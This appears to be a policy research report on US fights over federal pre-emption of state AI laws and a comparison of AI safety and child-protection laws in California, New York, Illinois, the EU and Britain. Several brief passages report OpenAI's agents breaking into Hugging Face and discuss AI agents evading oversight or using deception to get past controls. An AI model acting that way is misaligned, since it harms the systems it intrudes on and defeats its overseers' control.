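Pre-emption is a federal law or order that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies want it because they sell the same product in every state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the industry group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. The group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. Supporters of the state laws reply that Congress has passed nothing to put in their place.

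In spring 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. In June the Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz, presented it as a choice between American innovation and "the European-style regulations of the Biden administration". Seventeen Republican governors objected anyway. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state's musicians feared AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version but dropped the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

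That margin exaggerates the agreement, since Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was clearly going to lose. But the vote fits Culpepper's account well. The industry nearly got what it wanted in a bill about taxes and spending, and failed after the provision became widely known.

Leicht also thinks senators gave way in the vote because the opposition looked genuine, with Blackburn and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon speaking for it, and that a movement built by safety donors would have undermined that impression. But organised groups were already involved. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), on "our grassroots campaign" against the moratorium. ARI is a safety group connected to Public First, the election-spending network. Its involvement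 evidently didn't discredit the cause, although Bannon's audience probably mattered more to Republican senators than a petition did.

Leicht accepts that public anger is effective at blocking proposals. Artists, parents and people afraid of extinction could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what should replace it.

Trump renewed the push that November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. The table lists the main attempts, most of them taken from the Broadband Breakfast report above and the same outlet's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

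| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order creating a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | No court has yet settled the question |
| 20 March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
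| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year override of state laws on developing models | The sponsors replaced it |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal that state laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with an override in three areas | In committee, while one of its two authors rewrites it |

Pressure on states can get companies weaker AI laws without a vote in Congress. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits against the original by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes pre-emption, said the new version dropped important testing requirements. Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons for the change.

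### The draft of June 2026

The Great American AI Act came out of months of private talks between Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is the best test of Leicht's approach because each gave up something important. The draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model escapes oversight inside the company. It defined catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage, and set fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years.

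Safety groups opposed the draft at once. ARI began advertising against preemption in Trahan's district before the text was public. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* connects the campaign to dangers for children and civil rights. A coalition collected more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters, according to MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan*. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said it did not justify taking power from the states. Industry and labour groups also objected, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported.

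In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that ARI's advertisements ignored what the draft would do for safety, and that one used pictures of a vigil for dead children. He thinks the safety groups had bet on getting better offers later, as AI became more salient, and on tying themselves to the unions, child-safety campaigners and populists who had helped to defeat the moratorium. Most of those allies, he thinks, would never trade state laws for rules about frontier models. He worries that any politician with an unusual idea for making AI safer will now expect an attack advertisement.

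His description fits his theory. A coalition formed to stop one thing could not easily accept a bargain, and its advertisements were about whatever upset voters most.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He objected to the phrase "specifically regulating the development" of a model. No earlier law uses those words to override state law, so nobody could predict how many state laws a court would strike down. If the override covered only state laws on catastrophic risk, he wrote, most of the safety community would support the bill or stay neutral.

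Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in only three areas: openness about risk, outside audits and incident reports. *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" and Leicht calling it "actually worth going for". Trahan's staff chose these quotations, but both men had published their views of the earlier draft, and Bullock's opinion had clearly improved.

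ARI still wanted changes. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it pointed out that the override had no end date and would begin immediately, although the new audit system would take years to set up. It also disliked letting developers decide whether to release a dangerous model, even though the government could step in afterwards.

What improved the bill is unclear. Trahan's office credits feedback from interested groups, which included both lawyers' comments and angry advertisements. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face during those seven weeks, which may have influenced the revisions. The public campaign did not destroy the compromise, though Leicht had feared such campaigns might, and the revised text was more precise. Some groups campaigned loudly but also engaged carefully with the bill. Encode, which had supported the petition, later welcomed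 the revisions and promised to keep working with the sponsors.

### After the midterms

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced the override of state laws with a federal minimum. States could keep any law that was more protective, which is close to what ARI had asked for. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says the new Congress is far less likely to override state laws, because Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum.

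The safety groups were therefore right that a better text would come, but it isn't law and may be harder to pass. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto leaves room only for light regulation. A federal floor also gives companies little reason to help pass the bill, since they would have to follow both the federal law and stricter state laws.

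A different compromise may be possible. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia suggested that the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Matt Schruers, head of the industry group CCIA, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies mainly want consistent rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Their positions are closer than the advertisements suggested, at least on frontier models.

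Overall, the fight supports Culpepper's view on blocking laws, but only part of Leicht's claim about writing them. Most attempts to override state laws without replacing them went through a budget bill, an executive order or an agency, where few voters look. Publicity defeated the one attempt that came to a vote. But private talks also produced real duties for companies, which a simple theory of industry capture would not predict. Leicht himself thought the June draft was never likely to pass, and neither of the people who wrote it seemed to have the support of their party leaders, so the campaign against it probably did not prevent a law from passing.

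### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop building new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards. People worried about AI safety had helped to interest them in the subject. Leicht considers the bill a clear example of the harm salience can do. He calls it "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea", thinks it has almost no chance of passing, and says that even sympathisers defend it only as a way to send a message.

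The bill bears on long-term risk because it could slow the training of larger models. It would also bar exports of computing infrastructure, including AI chips, to countries without comparable safeguards, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead. But it would not itself require any model to be tested, and companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. It is much better suited to addressing voters' complaints about electricity and water, which is probably why two politicians with a long record of fighting large corporations chose it.

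Its supporters can reply that an extreme proposal makes moderate ones easier to accept. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect, and Leicht agrees that it has often helped moderate environmental groups. He doubts it would help here, because legislators may not be able to tell moderates from radicals when both depend on the same donors. So far there is little sign of the damage he predicts. Three Republicans backed the FRONTIER Act four months after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. A more serious danger is that Republican voters come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause.

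### How parties come to disagree

Most people don't have time to study a bill, so they look at which politicians support it. *Party Over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, shows how strong such cues can be. Cohen gave American students a description of a welfare programme that was either generous or strict. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which party supported the programme, they followed their own party, even if its programme went against their usual views.

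American public opinion on climate change split along party lines within about a decade. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that left out developing countries. In the late 1990s, just under half of each party's supporters told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with only about four in ten Republicans. A near-unanimous Senate vote, like the one on the AI moratorium, evidently does not prevent the parties from dividing later.

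Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied decades of news coverage to find the source of Republican doubts about climate change. They found that Democratic politicians appeared in it often, and concluded that many Republican voters had turned against the cause partly because Democrats were its best-known champions. If the same happened with AI, Sanders could lose Republican votes for a policy simply by supporting it.

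On some gun policies, legislators divided far more sharply than voters did. The National Rifle Association concentrated on sport and marksmanship until 1977, when activists took it over and made it a political force. Even so, 38 House Republicans voted to ban assault weapons in 1994, and 77 Democrats voted against it. In the 2022 House vote on a similar ban, only two Republicans supported it and five Democrats opposed it. Around nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for gun buyers in 2013, but only four Republican senators voted to extend them. Most supporters of the checks did not choose candidates based on the issue, while many opponents did.

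### Whether AI already divides the parties

In October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI. The 19-point gap is considerable, but most supporters of both parties agree, so voters have not divided along party lines.

Republicans and Democrats differ more over whom to trust. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats said they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trump had just returned to office, and a Democratic president would probably narrow or reverse that gap. This complicates legislation. Democrats are keener on strict rules, but for now they would have to give the new powers to officials whom Trump appoints. Republicans who support the same law have to consider what a Democratic president might do with it after 2028.

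Party leaders began to divide earlier than voters. The Republicans promised in 2024 to repeal President Biden's order on AI, and the next year the Commerce Committee attacked "European-style" rules, casting regulation as a Democratic policy. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on frontier models (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a House committee with no votes against, but then failed in the state Senate.

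Many Republicans have ignored these cues. Hawley and Blackburn have proposed AI rules of their own, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Cowardice* attacked Blackburn's, comparing them to Europe's. Bannon and Sanders, who agree about very little, both treat AI companies as a threat to ordinary people. Their alliance is loose and mostly concerns what to stop. Bannon has signed a petition against superintelligence, but that does not mean he would accept the taxes or federal agencies that Sanders might want. The alliance still helps prevent party division, because a Republican who hears the same warning from Bannon has less reason to treat it as a Democratic idea.

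The new Congress will make bipartisan cooperation harder. Democrats will run the committees, and they plan to investigate the AI companies and Trump's dealings with Nvidia. Republicans who vote for a law on frontier models could then appear to be helping Democrats attack the president. If Trahan goes ahead alone, the best-known bill on catastrophic risk will lose its Republican author.

Delaying public campaigns would probably not have prevented the party division. Republican leaders took their position in 2024 and early 2025, when AI was a minor issue for voters and protests about it were tiny. They were reacting to Biden and to the companies' complaints, neither of which depended on a popular movement. Most of the later attention came from electricity bills, fears about jobs and AI systems that broke into other companies' computers, and it would have been little different without safety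 campaigners.

They do have some control over who speaks for the cause. Four months after the White House's letter, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Utah's Republicans may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but opposing the president's staff on it did not prevent him from winning. He plans to introduce his bill again in 2027.

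## The laws that each kind of concern has produced

Three American states have enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Congress has not, but it has passed a law on one present harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

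The table compares the main laws in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and Britain. Where it gives both a sum and a percentage of turnover, the limit is whichever is higher.

| Law | Trigger | Harm addressed | Main duty | Maximum penalty | In force | Later changes and stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Veto of a stricter bill, then an expert report | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | State's yearly summaries of incidents start in 2027 |
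| New York RAISE Act | Expert warnings | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Much like California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 | Rewritten in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The California and New York laws | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Much like California's, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 | Audits start in 2028 |
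| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The same expert report | AI risks in general | Standards for outside assessors and a register of auditors | None for developers who decline an assessment | SB 813 on 1 January 2027 | Officials still have to write the standards |
| California SB 243 | Suicides of teenagers who used chatbots | Self-harm and sexual content | Have a procedure for suicidal users and remind children to take breaks | Damages of $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if greater | 1 January 2026 | Companies' yearly reports start in July 2027 |
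| EU ban on intimate imagery | Sexualised pictures made with the chatbot Grok | Fake intimate images and child abuse images | Do not supply or use AI for this purpose | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 2 December 2026 | None yet |
| UK Online Safety Act | Harm to children, above all Molly Russell's death | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | Assess the risks and reduce them | £18 million or 10% of turnover | March and July 2025 | Ministers promised in 2026 to cover all chatbots |
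| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT | Harms from copyright breaches to loss of control | Document models; test the most capable and reduce their risks | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Biased and unsafe automated decisions | Unfair treatment in hiring, credit and similar areas | Manage risks, check data and keep a person in charge | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 and August 2028 | Postponed from August 2026 and August 2027 |

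### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. A state Assembly analysis described the bill's subject as catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely and a written safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. The developer could not have released the model, or used it in its own business, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Independent audits would have started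 in January 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

A developer whose violation hurt someone, damaged property or threatened public safety could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

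Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards however people used them, even for basic tasks. He wanted rules informed by evidence of how AI was developing, but he did not think it was too early to act, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

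Part of this criticism was unfair. The bill required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027, so the definition of a dangerous model could have changed with the evidence. Newsom also had economic reasons to hesitate. He opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Silicon Valley opposed the bill, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The day he vetoed the bill, he announced that leading AI experts would advise the state on what to do instead.

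### What Newsom signed a year later

Wiener tried again on 7 January 2025 with SB 53, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The law protects employees who report a serious danger.

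Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan and can weaken it later, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law has no shutdown or audit requirement, and it doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. It is still stricter than a voluntary promise, because the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own plan.

Newsom's first two objections to SB 1047 apply equally to SB 53. The new law uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, and it also ignores how people use a model. According to its preamble, smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The two bills differ mainly in how much they demanded of developers, so that probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggested. He did get the evidence he had asked for, since the expert report came out before he signed SB 53, and the preamble cites it.

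Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. Among other changes, according to a California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why the narrower definition of an incident matters. Nobody died, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to tell California only if the agents had used deception to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in would have been much more likely to count under SB 1047, which defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own in a way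 no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

SB 53 does cover models that developers use internally, which a law on public releases would miss. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from these models. The summaries are confidential, so the public will learn little from them, but officials may find out about a dangerous model before it is on sale.

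### New York and Illinois

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's legislators had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough.

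Hochul proposed what Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls "a complete rewrite" of the bill. Negotiations seemed to have stalled before legislative leaders won back some of their provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that they amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

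The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers. The final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. Legislators kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, which it could use to make the law stricter without another vote.

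Illinois then went further than either state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as the first by a state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to an NBC News report relayed by AnIntent (2026).

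Illinois's legislators had less to fear than California's, because the leading AI companies are based elsewhere. But their law could affect the whole country, since the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market by the legislators' estimate (Dougherty, 2026). The audits check whether a company has complied with the law, which mostly means following a plan it wrote itself, so a company with a weak plan could pass easily.

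California returned to the subject that September with two laws. SB 813 sets up a system for approving organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The SB 813 system is voluntary for developers, according to a California Senate release from the bill's author. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a new state commission to write the standards, as a California Assembly analysis shows, but the final law leaves this to an existing agency. The standards may still be useful in Illinois, where companies will have to hire auditors from 2028 and will need a way to tell which ones are competent.

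### Chatbots and children in California

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, which offers AI companions. His mother sued the company and supported California's SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

Companies that offer companion chatbots must now have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including a referral to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a child, the chatbot has to remind the child at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The company must also take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for children. Families can sue companies that break this law, while only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's fines.

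Legislators weakened this bill too. An earlier version would have banned features that offer unpredictable rewards to keep people talking. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He thought it might amount to a total ban on children's use of such products. The veto resembles his treatment of SB 1047, although AB 1064 addressed harm that was already happening to children.

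### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. Her father, Ian, told the BBC about this in January 2019 and said that Instagram had helped to kill her. Within weeks, ministers were threatening social media companies with legislation, and Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm.

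The government had already promised an internet safety law in 2018. Two policy specialists, Lorna Woods and William Perrin, had also been developing an idea for the charity Carnegie UK that was broader than a ban on such images, which would have been the narrowest response. They argued that online companies should owe their users a duty of care, as employers do under health and safety law, and that a regulator should enforce it. The government adopted much of this approach in a white paper in April 2019. Molly's death made the plan more urgent and gave the public a person to associate with it. Kingdon would expect a problem and a ready solution to come together in this way.

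Parliament took another four and a half years to pass it. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". This increased the pressure on ministers, who had paused the bill that summer during a Conservative leadership contest. They later dropped the duties covering content that was legal but harmful to adults, after objections that those duties threatened free speech. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, more than seven years after Molly died.

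Beyond self-harm, the Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risk that people will use their services for terrorism, fraud, child abuse and many other offences. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice and can investigate and fine companies. When users of the social network X made sexualised pictures of women and children with its chatbot, Grok, Ofcom opened an investigation within weeks, in January 2026, without waiting for a new law.

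A chatbot that talks privately to one person could nevertheless fall outside the Act, because Parliament had written it mainly for search engines and for services where people share content with one another. In February 2026 ministers promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Extending a general system should be quicker than building a new one, because the regulator, the fines and much of the guidance already exist.

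### Two speeds in the European Union

The European Union responded to the Grok pictures by banning AI systems that make child abuse images or intimate images of people without their consent. Negotiators added the ban to a set of amendments to the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the amendments took effect in July 2026 and the ban on 2 December, less than a year after the scandal.

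The same amendments delayed protection from other present harms. Recruitment software, for example, will not have to meet the high-risk duties until December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Industry had also complained about the cost, and some civil rights groups thought the Commission was giving in to industry. Someone rejected by biased software in the meantime may never learn why, so she is much less likely to become the public face of a campaign than a woman whose fake picture has spread online.

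Duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. Every developer must document its model and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks", protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. It defines systemic risk broadly enough to include damage to public health and fundamental rights. The voluntary code that helps companies comply lists four risks for special attention: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

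Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, order a model off the market. It cannot yet fully enforce these duties for models on sale before August 2025, which have another year to comply. Some of the Act's rules for long-term risk thus became enforceable before many of its rules for biased decisions.

### Britain without a frontier AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has yet to introduce a bill. In October 2026 it was still divided over how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

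That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro).

The UK government did propose adding AI to a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, tabled on 19 October, would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and would leave the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the amendment would give the government wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere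 in the world.

Others expect much less from it. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that officials could gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but companies could keep near misses to themselves. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules, but the minister's answer suggests the clause's scope is unclear even to its sponsors.

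The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a separate law. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to stop dangerous development. The AI Security Institute still relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and forbid a model's release.

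The prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned soon afterwards that AI systems that build themselves without human control would be "a dangerous tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI, a planned international agreement and another £500 million for uses including model testing and defence against cyberattacks. It said the government would pass the cyber security bill but did not mention a bill on frontier AI.

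### Are laws on long-term risk always weak?

The American record mostly supports the claim that laws on long-term risk pass only in weak form. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the one bill that would have barred the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, and the law he signed lets companies write their own safety plans. New York cut its fines by 90% before its law took effect. Illinois's law does add audits, but SB 1047 would have required them two years earlier.

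However, these three laws are not independent evidence of how legislatures respond to long-term risk, because New York rewrote its law to match California's and Illinois built on both. If California's compromise on SB 53 had been stricter, the other two laws might have been as well.

The European Union is a clear exception. A general-purpose AI developer with €500 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million there, and the limit rises with the company's size. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation for companies of any size. European officials can also order a model off the market.

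Present-harm laws have been weakened too. SB 243 lost provisions, Newsom vetoed the stricter bill on children's chatbots, and Colorado replaced its law on biased decisions with a milder one. How strict a law is seems to depend at least as much on where it is passed as on which harm it addresses. The European Union allows fines based on turnover for both kinds of harm, while California set modest penalties in both SB 53 and SB 243.

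### Do laws on present harms pass faster?

In California in 2025, the two kinds of law took about the same time to pass. SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature and SB 243 took 256, and both took effect on 1 January 2026. The similarity is not very informative, because the state's legislative calendar forces most successful bills through between January and October.

Counting from the event behind each law gives no clearer answer, because a risk that has not yet materialised has no date to count from. SB 243 came 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death, and SB 53 came about 20 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. But the count for SB 53 could just as reasonably start at the extinction statement of May 2023, which makes it 28 months, or at the 2015 open letter, which makes it more than ten years.

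The fastest and slowest laws in the table both address present harms. The European Union banned fake intimate images within a year, while the Online Safety Act took almost six years from Molly Russell's death. The ban forbids one thing that hardly anyone defends, and negotiators could add it to a bill already in progress. The Act created a whole regulatory system and raised hard questions about free speech. A law's scope and whether a suitable bill is already available therefore explain its speed better than the kind of concern behind it.

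A law can also pass too quickly to survive a court challenge. By mid-September 2024, Newsom had signed eight of the year's 38 AI bills, including some on election tampering, according to Pillsbury (2024). About two weeks after Newsom signed one law against election deepfakes, a federal judge blocked most of it, ruling that it probably violated freedom of speech.

Present harms have produced more laws than catastrophic risk has. In his message vetoing the one major bill on catastrophic risk, Newsom said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. There are many separate present harms, and a legislator can write a short bill about each.

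### Does either kind crowd out the other?

California has passed laws on long-term risk and laws on present harms in the same years. If the first kind displaced the second, California would be a likely place to see it. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart. In 2026 legislators passed the two audit laws along with rules on AI in health care and a wider transparency law, as *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* shows. New York passed rules for chatbots and synthetic media in the same year as the RAISE Act.

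The veto of SB 1047 offers a little support for the reverse effect, in which laws on known risks displace laws on catastrophic ones. Newsom cited the bills on known risks as evidence that he was already dealing with AI, which may have made SB 1047 easier to reject. But industry opposition was strong enough that he might well have vetoed it anyway.

California's governor signs hundreds of bills a year, so passing one AI bill doesn't have to prevent another from passing. The British government has far fewer opportunities to legislate. The frontier AI bill it promised has not appeared in more than two years, while ministers have found time for a cyber security bill and for measures on chatbots. But ministers also wanted American investment and were reluctant to regulate American companies more strictly than the US government did, which could explain the delay even if the bills were not competing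 for parliamentary time.

The European amendments delayed the duties for high-risk systems just as the duties for general-purpose models became enforceable. The Commission attributed the delay to unfinished standards and had planned the enforcement date for general-purpose models since 2024, so comparing the dates could wrongly suggest that long-term risk took priority. To find out whether one concern displaced another, researchers would need to know which bills officials stopped drafting and why, and a list of enacted laws leaves those bills out.

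## Whether one set of policies can serve both concerns

A legislature with little time for AI would not have to choose between present harms and long-term risk if one law reduced both. Researchers were looking for common ground years before ChatGPT. They differ mainly over how much people focused on present harms and people focused on long-term risk would have to agree on first.

### Proposals to end the choice

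In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides presentists and futurists and noted that both can start from the same moral principle. Someone who values all lives equally may object to racial bias in software used to judge criminals. If she also counts future generations, who could far outnumber the living, she may decide that this bias matters little compared with a technology that might end humanity. Baum proposed grouping AI researchers instead by whether they build AI to benefit society or only for the intellectual achievement.

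He thought people who wanted to benefit society could work together to make that aim normal in their field, fix technical faults that affect weak and powerful systems alike, and get people who understand AI into government. He advised them to talk mostly about near-term AI, because more people care about it. A researcher used to asking whom today's software harms would probably keep asking when the software is much more capable.

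This regrouping no longer works well, because the heads of the leading AI companies say they are working for humanity's benefit, which puts them in the same group as their critics. Baum also relayed a legal scholar's suggestion to word laws generally enough to outlast changes in technology, for example by requiring developers to choose the design that is more beneficial to society. A judge would have no way to decide whether a company had obeyed such a law.

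*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that people who fear far more advanced AI should care now about the policies and working relationships that begin with today's problems, because these could affect how society handles such systems. It adds that people who work on privacy or bias could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term.

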